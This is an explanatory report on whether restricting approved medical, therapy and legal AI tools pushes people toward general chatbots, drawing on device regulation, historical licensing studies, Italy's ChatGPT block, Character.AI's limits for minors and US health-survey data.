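# Shadow use of general chatbots where approved professional AI tools are blocked

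## Shadow use, and why rules reach some chatbots and not others

Shadow use is the use of a general chatbot for a professional task, such as diagnosing an illness or preparing a court case, without the oversight that would cover a tool approved for that task. General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are AI assistants that companies sell for any purpose and that no regulator has reviewed for professional advice. Governments, professional bodies and institutions restrict purpose-built AI tools in medicine, therapy, law and schooling to protect the people who would rely on them, but most of those people can still open a general chatbot on their phones. Whether the restrictions lead people to use general chatbots is a separate question from whether those people end up safer.

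For a November 2025 meeting of its outside advisers on digital health, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, described a hypothetical patient with major depressive disorder and bouts of tearfulness. The patient has consistently turned down therapy but would try software that provides it (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). If a rule keeps that software off the market, the patient could look for an approved tool elsewhere, perhaps one that a neighbouring state allows. They could see a professional, though they have refused so far and may not be able to find one. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 60% of mental health professionals have no openings for new patients. They could type the same troubles into ChatGPT. Or they could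 do nothing and hope that the depression passes.

An approved tool is an AI product built for a professional task that the responsible regulator or institution has cleared, licensed or adopted. A restriction is any law, licensing rule, approval requirement or institutional ban that delays or blocks such a tool, whether the tool is awaiting clearance or already in use. Shadow use is displaced if it happens because a restriction removed or delayed an approved tool, and parallel if it would have happened anyway. If the depressed patient was already talking to ChatGPT every night before the rule took effect, doing so afterwards is parallel use, even if it looks like a result of the rule.

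### Licences, device approval and institutional bans

State licensing laws reserve certain activities, such as psychotherapy, for people who have trained, passed an examination and accepted a board's discipline. Anyone else who gives the reserved kind of advice can be penalised for unauthorised practice, which is also the main legal obstacle to AI tools that would advise people without lawyers. In August 2025 Illinois applied this idea to therapy software. The stated purpose of its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is to have qualified, licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy, and to protect consumers from unlicensed providers, including AI. But the Act exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) notes, so its reach depends heavily on what a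 provider claims to offer. In *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, published that September by the University of Illinois's Institute of Government and Public Affairs, Gerke, a law professor at the university, said that the law stops companies from marketing AI as a therapist and that some apps appeared to have left the state, but that patients could still turn to ChatGPT for much the same conversation.

Device approval applies to a product. In Britain, whose process is typical, the maker must first settle whether the product has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. If it does, that purpose also determines its risk class, from I to III, which sets how much evidence the maker must produce and whether an outside body must certify the result. After launch, the maker must keep monitoring for harm. A product without a medical purpose is exempt from all these requirements, including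 monitoring, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report from Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The American system starts with the same step. MedTech Dive reported that by the second half of 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

An institutional ban is cruder than device regulation but wider in one respect, because it can name ChatGPT. A device regulator cannot easily do that, since it acts on the medical claims made for a product. A hospital, school or firm decides which software runs on its own computers and network, and it can forbid staff or pupils to use anything else and discipline those who do. But a doctor can use a chatbot on a phone over mobile data, and the hospital may never learn what the doctor asked. The ban also does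 not apply to patients at home.

### Intended use

Medical device law depends on a product's intended use, meaning the purpose its maker declares for it. In Britain, the evidence of that purpose is the label, the instructions and the advertising. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which covers software that listens to a consultation and writes it up, compares two programs with identical functions. The first summarises the conversation for the clinician to check and is not a medical device. The second is a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not change this, because the medical claim is still in the sales material.

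Whether a chatbot is regulated as a medical device can depend on how its developer describes it. The MHRA wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that general-purpose language models were unlikely to qualify as devices if their developers made no medical claims, but that models adapted or promoted for medicine probably would. So a company that sells a chatbot to treat depression has to prove that it works and is safe under normal conditions of use, while a company whose general chatbot gives a similar reply to the same tearful message does not. Under American guidance, a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder counts as medical, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance*. Kwesi and colleagues give the example of Replika, a companion chatbot that can offer to "calm anxiety" as a wellness product because it does not claim to treat a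 condition.

Even in 2024, an unapproved model's answers could come close to those of a regulated product. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 after instructing them to stay within the limits that the FDA sets for software that is not a device, which meant giving no specific diagnosis or directive in an emergency. Each model was given five emergencies, including sepsis, stroke and opioid overdose, five times each. GPT-4 broke the limits in every response and Llama-3 in 52% of them. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own list of answers, where Llama-3 proposes aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an overdose. Both models are long out of date, but the legally important finding is that an instruction in the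 prompt did not keep their output within the limits for unregulated software.

An obvious objection is that regulators should judge a product by how people use it, whatever its maker says. US law already does this in part. Under the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a federal regulation, intended use means the seller's objective intent. Evidence of that intent can include the product's design or the seller's knowledge that people use it for a purpose that appears in no label or advertisement. Taken literally, that could cover a company that knows its users ask for diagnoses. The regulation does protect firms that merely know clinicians use a device in unapproved ways, but only if the device has already been through the FDA's process or is exempt from it, and neither is true of a general chatbot. Martin and Peile (2026), writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argue that the intended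 use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service within ChatGPT, already includes diagnosis from symptoms and that the FDA should step in.

The FDA has not taken that course. Its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the committee's chair opened the November 2025 meeting by setting broadly available AI tools aside, although several speakers focused almost entirely on them. The law firm Covington & Burling's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's August 2026 discussion paper left open which generative AI functions count as devices. British guidance is firmer, stating that misuse by users does not in itself give a product a new intended purpose.

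Regulating a general model directly also raises a practical problem. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a system built for one task can be tested against an obvious target, on a bounded set of inputs, with results that another tester can reproduce. A general model can't be tested this way, because the same model writes children's stories and drafts legal documents. Rules for the whole model therefore tend to focus on technical properties such as its size, which are a poor guide to whether its advice on chest pain is sound. The paper recommends rules aimed at particular uses and their effects. Such rules work well when a hospital installs a model to sort emergency patients, because the hospital can be held responsible for it, but much less well for shadow use, where the patient picks the use and nobody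 else is involved.

To close the gap, delegates at the MHRA's workshop in February 2026 strongly recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. They worried that if makers of regulated tools add strict guardrails, patients will drift to general models that have none. They offered no measurements to support this prediction. If general chatbots did refuse, some of the patients who now consult them would go to regulated sources and others would go without advice, so the value of the proposal depends on how many would do each.

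Users may not know whether privacy rules cover the chatbot they are using. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support, and some wrongly believed that HIPAA, the health privacy law that binds licensed therapists, also protected those conversations. The sample was small. Recruitment also favoured people at ease with technology, so the misunderstanding could well be more common in other groups.

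### The arithmetic of a restriction

Suppose a restriction removes a tool that harms a share hS of its users over some fixed period. Of those users, a share d moves to a general chatbot with harm rate hG, a share p goes to a professional with harm rate hP, and a share n does nothing and comes to harm at rate hN. The restriction improves safety only if

d·hG + p·hP + n·hN < hS

The left side is the average harm rate of the places where people end up, weighted by how many go to each. This average can leave out people who find an equivalent approved tool elsewhere. Their harm rate stays the same, so they make the restriction's effect smaller without changing its direction.

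The rates in this example are invented to illustrate the mechanics. Suppose the blocked tool harms 1% of its users, the general chatbot 3%, and professionals 0.5%, while 2% of people who go without help come to harm. Half of the tool's former users turn to the general chatbot, a fifth to a professional, and the rest go without help.

| Where former users go | Share | Harm rate | Harms per 1,000 former users |
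|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 50% | 3% | 15 |
| Professional | 20% | 0.5% | 1 |
| Nothing | 30% | 2% | 6 |
| Total after the restriction | 100% | 2.2% | 22 |
| Blocked tool, before | 100% | 1% | 10 |

With these numbers, the restriction more than doubles the harm. It reduces harm only when the blocked tool's own harm rate is above 2.2%, and the rate for a really dangerous product is well above that.

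In this example, the restriction could do more harm than good even without shadow use. If no one turned to a general chatbot and everyone either saw a professional or got no help, more than two thirds would have to reach the professional before the restriction did less harm than the tool it removed. If the share of people choosing each option stayed as it is, the restriction and the tool would do equal harm once the general chatbot's harm rate fell to 0.6%. Improvements in general chatbots therefore make it less harmful to block the specialised ones, but also weaken the case for having them.

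Defenders of approval rules can fairly object that nobody knows hS. A regulator holds a tool back because no one has yet measured how often it does harm, and a market open to any product would include some far worse than the one in the table. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen made a related case to the FDA's advisers, saying that the agency had cleared earlier digital devices on limited evidence and that AI therapy tools needed rigorous trials. Approval can also lower hS, since makers who expect a trial design their tools with it in mind. The right comparison for an approval requirement is therefore between a screened tool that arrives late, with shadow use in the meantime, and an unscreened tool that arrives now. The formula still applies during the delay, but hS has to be the rate for the unscreened tool.

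Harms from parallel use have to be excluded when calculating how much harm a restriction adds. Suppose that 300 of the 500 people in the first row were already asking the general chatbot for the same kind of advice while they used the approved tool, and suppose for simplicity that the harms from the two add up. Those 300 people suffered 9 harms from the chatbot before the restriction and suffer 9 after it. The true total before was therefore 19 rather than 10, and the total after is still 22, so the restriction added 3 harms per 1,000 rather than the 12 implied by the table. A critic who assumed that every former user now on ChatGPT went there because of the rule would overstate the added harm fourfold.

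Benefits need the same treatment. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the FDA's advisers that in a randomised trial, his team's therapy chatbot, Therabot, strongly improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Blocking such a tool removes those benefits along with any harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 in 1,000 users recover with the blocked tool, 150 with a general chatbot, 300 with a professional and 100 with nothing. If users move to the alternatives in the same shares as before, 165 recover after the restriction, a loss of 35. A restriction can therefore prevent harm and still leave people worse off overall, and how many lost recoveries equal one prevented suicide is a matter of judgement. Some of the lost recoveries may already be counted as harm, since untreated depression is itself a harm, and an analyst has to count each outcome only once.

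### Evidence for displacement

A rise in chatbot use after a ban is weak evidence that the ban caused it, because use has been rising nearly everywhere. Behaviour can also change sharply for reasons unrelated to AI rules. In a 2021 national survey that Kwesi and colleagues cite, 22% of American adults had used a chatbot advertised for mental health, and 57% of those users had started during the COVID-19 pandemic. Anyone who studied a restriction from early 2020 by simply comparing use before and after would have mistaken the pandemic's effect for the restriction's.

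The better design compares the change in the restricted place with the change over the same months in a similar place without a restriction. Suppose the share of adults who take emotional troubles to general chatbots rises from 20% to 34% in a state that bans therapy apps, and from 20% to 30% in a neighbouring state without a ban. Of the 14-point rise, 10 points would probably have happened anyway, and the remaining 4 are displaced use. If 8% of adults in the first state had been using the banned apps, about half of them moved to general chatbots, and that fraction is d.

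This inference assumes that use followed the same trend in both states before the ban, so the researcher needs several earlier measurements in each. These have to measure use for the specific task, since total ChatGPT traffic mostly reflects homework, emails and recipes. If the ban caused the increase in use, the rise should be steepest in the groups that relied most on the banned apps. A full estimate also needs p and n, which means asking the same people whether they found a therapist or gave up. Asking users why they switched is a weaker substitute, because few people can say what they would have done without the ban.

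When a maker withdraws a product everywhere at once, as the maker of the American therapy chatbot Woebot did with its app in 2025, researchers have no unaffected state to use as a comparison. They have to follow individual former users and compare them with similar people who never had the app, even though people who seek out a therapy chatbot probably differ from others in ways that no survey records.

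## What people did after earlier restrictions and withdrawals

Long before chatbots existed, economists studied what people do when a rule takes away a cheap service, usually with occupational licensing as the example. A licence requirement keeps out the least skilled providers, but it also tends to raise prices, and some customers respond by doing the job themselves or hiring someone without a licence. Svorny (1997) explains in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, a survey of this research, that average quality can fall if enough customers do this. In the harm formula, amateur work corresponds to the general chatbot.

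### Electricians and accidental electrocutions

Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston published a much-retold test of this idea in 1981. They studied seven licensed occupations, using existing counts as signs of bad service in each. For electricians, they used accidental deaths by electric shock. According to Svorny, they argued that places with stricter licensing had fewer licensed electricians, and that places with fewer licensed electricians had more deaths by electric shock. Carroll and Gaston concluded that licensing lowered the quality of the service people received.

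The rules kept out would-be electricians who could not meet the requirements, so householders could not hire these cheaper workers. They could instead hire an unlicensed handyman, do the work themselves, or leave a faulty socket alone, which is also dangerous. The number of deaths is not enough to establish which of these happened. Svorny notes that a fatal shock could follow bad professional work as well as a botched home repair.

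Most later accounts leave out this uncertainty. Stokes, in *Electrician Licensing In Missouri*, a short piece for the free-market Show-Me Institute, argues that licensing raises costs, which leads to more amateur repairs and therefore more accidents. Fung, in *Licensed to Kill?*, is a little more careful about the cause but adds that the seven states with the strictest rules had up to ten times more accidental electrocutions than the national average.

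That figure is evidence against the explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that house wiring and amateur repairs cause a quarter of accidental electrocutions in an average state, and that things like power lines and industrial machinery cause the rest. For the total to reach ten times the average, deaths from wiring and repairs would have to rise 37-fold, and it is hard to believe that more expensive electricians could cause that. The figure more likely comes from a small state, where a few extra deaths change the rate a lot, or from a state with many farms and overhead lines.

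Rural states complicate the whole comparison. Electricians are scarcer where customers are scattered, and if farm work also exposes more people to live current, a state can have few electricians and many electrocutions without licensing causing either. Svorny warns that researchers on licensing often mistake such correlations for effects of licensing. She adds that the pass rate in the licensing exam, a common measure of strictness, depends partly on who chooses to take it.

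Better accident records would help, but official statistics often lack the necessary detail. The Scottish Government's *Regulation of electricians in Scotland* explains that national fire statistics do not record whether a householder, an unqualified electrician or a qualified one installed the wiring. Nobody can therefore use them to work out how many fires come from amateur work.

The result also varies by occupation. In another 1981 study, Carroll and Gaston found that the states with the most restrictive rules had better lawyers. Stokes extends the electrician argument to dentists, claiming that people in states with stricter dental licensing have worse teeth. But *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of Air Force recruits that found no such difference between strict and lenient states, although basic dental work cost more in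 the strict ones. Amateur repairs may well explain some of the electrocutions, but we can't determine how many from the 1981 electrician result.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the midwife licensing laws that Anderson and colleagues studied. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states began requiring midwives to be licensed. At the time, most women gave birth at home with one attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, so a change in the quality of midwives could have a direct, measurable effect on the number of mothers who died.

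The laws shut out midwives who could not or would not qualify. A South Carolina state health official wrote in 1920 that the typical midwife there was a grandmother, great-aunt or family friend who came to "help out" at a birth and could not write her own name. Clients of excluded midwives could turn to a licensed midwife, a doctor, or a relative who still attended births informally. Doctors were not clearly safer, because they used forceps too often and carried infection from their other patients. Several studies at the time found more deaths among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives.

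The statistical model compares the change in states that passed a law with the change in the others:

ln(M) = b·L + controls + state effect + year effect + error

M is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, and L is 1 when the state requires a licence and 0 when it does not. The state effect accounts for lasting differences in danger between states, the kind that undermine the electrician result. The year effect accounts for national changes, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. The remaining effect, b, is the net effect of every response to the law, including better training, higher prices and any switch to cheaper and worse attendants.

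In the simplest version, b was −0.076, which corresponds to a fall in maternal deaths of about 7%, or roughly 47 fewer deaths per 100,000 births at the average rate of the time, 648. The estimate stayed between 7% and 8% after adding controls for population, other health laws, and the quality of water and milk. One historical estimate is that midwives attended 40% of births in the years before the First World War. If that is right, and if the laws did not change that share, deaths among midwives' own clients fell by about 18%.

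Several checks support the conclusion that the laws reduced deaths. Maternal deaths were not already falling faster in the year before a law took effect. Deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth did not change with the laws, so a general improvement in hygiene is an unlikely explanation. Attendants sometimes hid a death in childbirth by recording another cause, but Anderson and colleagues found no rise in deaths from the causes attendants were likely to have recorded. As expected, the effect on infants was largest among nonwhite infants, whose mothers relied on midwives far more than white mothers did. Their deaths fell by 9.6%, while the estimate for white infants was small and could easily have been due to chance.

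The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Among 539 towns and cities, the estimated fall was 19% to 22%, but only 6.7% once the model allowed each place its own long-term trend. Midwives attended about half of births in 1900 and only 9% by 1940, yet the estimated effect of licensing fell only from 8.4 log points (a measure close to a percentage) before 1920 to 6.1 afterwards. If midwives had attended just 13% of births, a 7% fall in all maternal deaths would mean that deaths among their clients had fallen by more than half. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from something else that changed when the laws passed. Alternatively, it may reflect that Southern states, where midwives probably still attended more births than elsewhere, passed several of the later laws.

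Anderson and colleagues could not follow individual women, so they inferred what mothers did after licensing from the supply of midwives. Census returns suggest that licensing added about 12 professional midwives per 100,000 women of childbearing age, compared with an average of 74, though this could be chance. Even a small increase would have covered many births, because an untrained attendant typically handled one or two births a year and a licensed midwife in the North as many as 50. No one counted the untrained attendants, so the number of mothers who kept using them is unknown.

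Some of that use was legal. Missouri exempted women who charged nothing and did not practise as a profession, Texas exempted those who did not advertise, and Utah allowed unlicensed help in an emergency or where no licensed practitioner lived nearby. Other providers left. Illinois passed the first law of this kind in 1877, and a year later its health board estimated that at least 1,400 people without medical degrees had been forced out of the state for practising without a licence. If some of them set up practice in neighbouring states, part of the harm that Illinois avoided moved there with them.

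Midwifery licences were often easy to get. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and willingness to call a doctor, with no exam. In South Carolina a midwife had to learn basic hygiene and the signs of a difficult birth, and attend four deliveries under a nurse's supervision. Laws like these train many existing providers and let them keep working. But deaths fell more in states that required a diploma from a recognised school, so leniency does not explain the results.

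### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off Italian users for about four weeks. Unlike licensing, the order applied to a general chatbot itself, so Italians who got around the block were going back to the same product.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined Italy's block of ChatGPT. It compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The block was announced without warning, so Italian programmers had no time to prepare, and a change that appeared only in Italy probably came from the block. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

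Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, to study how people responded to Italy's block. They compared Italy with a synthetic Italy, a weighted mix of other countries whose combined figures had matched Italy's before the block. Relative to this comparison, the use of tools for getting round censorship rose significantly in Italy after the block.

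A 50% drop in output is surprisingly large from losing a product that was four months old. If ChatGPT users produced 40% of the code and all of them stopped work, output would fall by only 40%. The drop may partly reflect time that programmers spent looking for a way round the block, or unusually heavy use of ChatGPT among the most productive. The search and Tor figures cover Italians in general. They show that people found ways round the block, but not that this is why programmers' output recovered, since some may have gone back to their old methods or switched to another coding tool.

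The study covers a single early episode, when blocked users had few comparable chatbots to choose from, so the obvious response was to get around the block. Someone who loses one chatbot today can open another in a minute. This probably makes the disruption shorter and the switch harder to detect, because a user who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini doesn't need to search for a tool to bypass censorship. The study also looked at programmers, who are more likely than most people to know how to disguise their location, so research on Italian patients or teenagers might have found slower adaptation.

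### Character.AI and users under 18

Character.AI lets users create and talk to AI characters, including boyfriends, wizards and therapists. In October 2025, while facing lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, the company announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. The limit took effect on 25 November. The characters were never an approved tool, but the case is a useful comparison because the restriction removed a service that many teenagers used for comfort.

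Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, describe the people with the most to lose. They analysed what 4,172 users wrote on the company's official server on Discord, a chat platform. Half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17, and 59% of users had created their own characters. They sorted users' motives into managing emotions, experimenting creatively, and working out who they were.

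People with these different motives may turn to different substitutes. A teenager who wants comfort at night can get something similar from ChatGPT. One who is halfway through a long romance with a character may prefer another role-play service, such as Chai, or the fan fiction and role-play forums that predate chatbots. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts, found that users often wanted romantic role-play or a story to take part in, and wanted companionship less than the popular account suggests. Those users may find a general chatbot a poor replacement and be less likely to move to one than the therapy example implies.

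There is little evidence on what teenagers did next. Kieserman and colleagues finished collecting Reddit posts by July 2025, months before the announcement, and Blake and colleagues were writing before the limit took effect. Their studies describe teenagers' demand for the service before the limit but cannot show where they went afterward. Some of teenagers' later use of other companions will also be a continuation of what they were already doing alongside the service, since Kieserman and colleagues cite an estimate that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion by spring 2025.

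Teenagers may also give a false age, which could leave them worse off than moving elsewhere. Character.AI had already given its younger users different settings, including limits on the styles of chat they could choose. A 16-year-old who passes as an adult can keep chatting but loses those protections, and the company's figures then include them as an adult instead of a teenager.

Losing an AI companion suddenly can itself cause distress. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers and found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. Platform changes and service interruptions were among the things that affected how much control users felt they had. Blake and colleagues cite earlier cases among adults and children, including a Replika update that led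 users to say their companion had had a "lobotomy", and the abrupt end of Moxie, a robot for children.

Many users also worry about how much they use these services. Kieserman and colleagues gathered 830 Reddit posts about "addiction" to Character.AI, and some users complained that its characters pushed sexual content on them. A teenager could reasonably want limits and still object to suddenly losing a companion. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting departing users take their data and giving them technical and emotional support.

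These samples can't show what share of users moved, stopped or lied about their age. Namvarpour and colleagues began with 895,600 posts and ended with quotations from 3,930. They scored posts for words that suggested attachment, distress or overuse, then used a language model to judge which posters were probably teenagers. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model missed about a quarter of those labelled as written by teenagers, and it was wrong about roughly one in twenty of the posts it attributed to them. The method suits a study of what troubled users experience, but it would seldom capture teenagers who stopped without much distress.

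### Conditions that favour displacement

How quickly people switch depends on how similar the substitute is and whether anyone has to approve it. In Italy, programmers' output recovered after two business days. Rewiring a house is harder, and amateurs know it is dangerous. A general chatbot is easier to turn to than either a tool for bypassing censorship or do-it-yourself wiring, and its answers sound much like those of an approved tool, so users have little reason to feel they have moved to something worse.

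People are also more likely to look for a substitute when their need is urgent. A woman in labour could not decide to go without help, and a programmer with a deadline had to finish the work somehow. A teenager can give up a story, though perhaps not a nightly source of comfort. A rule that blocks help with a panic attack or an eviction hearing should therefore push a larger share of its users to substitutes than one that blocks entertainment.

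Displacement also depends on which options the rule leaves available. Licensed midwives were available from the start in many states, and each could replace many occasional attendants. An approved AI tool could do this on a far larger scale, since the same software can serve every patient in a country. But until a regulator approves one, patients have no approved option, a situation American mothers never faced. Midwifery laws are therefore a good model for a rule that requires training and lets qualified providers continue, but not for one that leaves nothing approved for years. Svorny describes a milder alternative, certification, in which the state identifies qualified providers but does not forbid the others. It removes no existing options, but protects only the customers who take it into account.

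Enforcement also seems to have helped the midwifery laws. Deaths fell most in cities, where officials applied the law more strictly than in the countryside. Private chatbot conversations are more like births in the countryside, because no official sees them. If strict rules apply only to approved tools, people will tend to move to other tools. Some midwives' clients probably switched too, but often to an attendant who knew to wash her hands and when to send for a doctor.

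## Why American patients ask general chatbots about their health

If restrictions on medical AI push patients towards general chatbots, some of those patients should say so when pollsters ask why they use chatbots. Pollsters asked this in three large American surveys between October 2025 and June 2026, and in a fourth they asked which chatbots people had used and what they did next. Together the four surveys covered more than 18,000 adults. Most users wanted a quick answer, while a smaller group, mostly young or poor, had trouble seeing or paying for a doctor.

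### How many people ask

KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults online and by telephone between 24 February and 2 March. In the past year, 32% had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice, 29% about physical health and 16% about mental health. Professionals were still the most common source (80%), followed by search engines (68%).

Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults between 27 October and 22 December 2025 for West Health, a group of nonprofits concerned with ageing and the cost of care. 25% had used AI for health information or advice, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026). In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots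 for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). In a survey of 8,000 adults in December 2025, 32% had ever asked a chatbot for health information, according to Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care*.

| Survey | Dates | Adults | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock Health | 1–23 December 2025 | 8,000 | Ever asked a chatbot about at least one of four health topics | 32% |
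| West Health and Gallup | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Has used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Used AI for health information or advice in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes | 34% |

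These totals look alike partly by chance, because the pollsters counted different things. In May, KFF asked people how often they used AI tools to find health information and advice. Its full results show that 7% did so every day, 13% at least once a week, 9% at least once a month and 31% "occasionally", while 41% never did. The 29% in the table leaves out the occasional users. Including them brings the total to about 60%, nearly double the share KFF had found ten weeks earlier when it asked about the past year. Use can't have doubled in that time. Someone who vaguely remembers asking ChatGPT about a rash can easily answer "occasionally", while a question about the past year makes people think of a particular occasion.

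The cut-off for counting someone as a user can even reverse a survey's headline. In a Pew survey from October 2025, 7% of adults used chatbots for health information often or extremely often, and 59% never did. The market research firm EMARKETER reported these figures under the headline *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*, but the same answers would have supported a headline saying that two in five Americans use them.

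Longer lists of examples also raise the total. In June, Pew asked chatbot users whether they "ever use" chatbots for each of eight purposes, and Kikuchi and colleagues counted anyone who said yes to at least one. In February, Pew had listed medical advice among general chatbot uses, and only 20% chose it. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) describes that 20% as a share of chatbot users, which would make it about 10% of all adults. Even as a share of all adults, it would be far below the 34% in June.

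The Gallup survey seems to contain two totals for recent users of AI for health information. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 14% of recent users skipped a visit to a professional because of information or advice from AI, and estimates that this is 14 million adults. That implies about 100 million recent users, or 38% of American adults, but the headline figure of 25% is only about 66 million. The results by topic also imply the larger total. In West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, 24% of all adults had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days, compared with 59% of recent users, so recent users would be about 41% of adults. Some people probably said no to a general question about health, then remembered looking up a drug side effect when another question mentioned side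 effects.

The Gallup survey also counted AI tools other than chatbots. Of its recent users, 61% had used a general conversational tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot, 55% had used AI built into a web search, such as the summaries Google places above its results, and many had used both. Someone who reads one of those summaries may not have meant to consult an AI, so the Gallup total overstates deliberate use of general chatbots. Pew asked about health only among the 51% of people who already used a chatbot, so its total is less likely to include accidental use.

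Trends are easier to trust when a survey repeats the same question. In KFF's surveys, monthly use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. Rock Health recorded a rise from 16% to 32% in one year.

### Speed, privacy and cost

KFF asked 458 people who use AI for health whether each reason on a list was a major reason, a minor one or not a reason. Wanting quick or immediate information or support was a major reason for 65%. Wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional was a major reason for 41%, and feeling more comfortable looking things up privately was for 36%. For 28%, a major reason was receiving test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Only 19% gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason, and 18% gave not having a regular professional or not being able to get an appointment. The margin of error for these users is 6 percentage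 points either way, so the one-point difference between the last two means little.

Gallup asked recent users whether they had used an AI tool or chatbot for each of twelve reasons. Quick answers and additional information were each a reason for 71%, and 67% were curious about what the AI would say. AI was used for personal research before seeing a doctor by 59% and after by 56%, and 42% wanted help outside normal business hours. Fewer gave cost as a reason: West Health reports that 27% did not want to pay for a visit and 14% could not. Another 16% could not get access to a professional, 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by one, and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

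Gallup asked separately about not wanting to pay and being unable to pay, and people who have the money can still give the first reason. Among recent users, 32% of those in households earning less than $24,000 a year cited inability to pay, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. KFF found a similar pattern, with cost a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 and 29% of users under 30. Lack of a regular professional or an appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30 but only 6% of those aged 50 and over.

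Pew's figures on cost look much higher, with 43% of chatbot users, or 22% of all adults, using one "to get health information at little to no cost" (Pew Research Center, 2026, question-by-question results). But an insured person with a good doctor can also like that ChatGPT is free, so this answer is poor evidence of hardship. Speed was again the most common answer, at 55% of chatbot users. Half used a chatbot to work out what was causing symptoms, 39% to understand lab results, and 35% to get information they were uncomfortable talking about.

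People often have several of these reasons at once. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. After seeing an endocrinologist, she used AI to understand her lab results. She also asks ChatGPT and Copilot whether an ailment is worth taking time off for. Wilson can see a doctor, but an appointment takes time away from work. Tiffany Davis, who lives in Texas and takes weight-loss injections, tells ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor, and usually consults it before booking an appointment.

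### Seeing a professional afterwards

Among people who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other professional. Among those who had asked about their mental health, 42% did. The mental health figure comes from only 234 people and has a margin of error of 8 percentage points. About 12% of all adults asked AI about their physical health and did not follow up, and about 9% did the same for their mental health.

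Young adults were the least likely to follow up with a professional. KFF found that 36% of adults under 30 had asked a chatbot about their physical health, and that 21% of all adults under 30 had asked without following up, about twice the share among older adults. More than half of the young adults who asked therefore did not follow up.

Many people who didn't follow up with a doctor after asking a chatbot may not have needed to. Nutrition and exercise were the most common subject in the Gallup survey, and few people need a doctor for questions such as how much protein lentils contain. KFF did not report why people didn't follow up. Its figures therefore combine people who had a trivial question or were correctly reassured by the chatbot with the clearly worrying cases, those who were wrongly reassured or couldn't get an appointment.

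In the Gallup survey, 84% of recent users still saw a professional, but 14% said they had skipped a visit they would otherwise have made because of what the AI told them. That figure relies on people's guesses about what they would have done. It also does not measure whether chatbots displaced approved tools, because these people gave up a visit to a doctor. Some of the skipped visits were probably unnecessary, and 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. But 11% said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, and others may have received unsafe advice without noticing.

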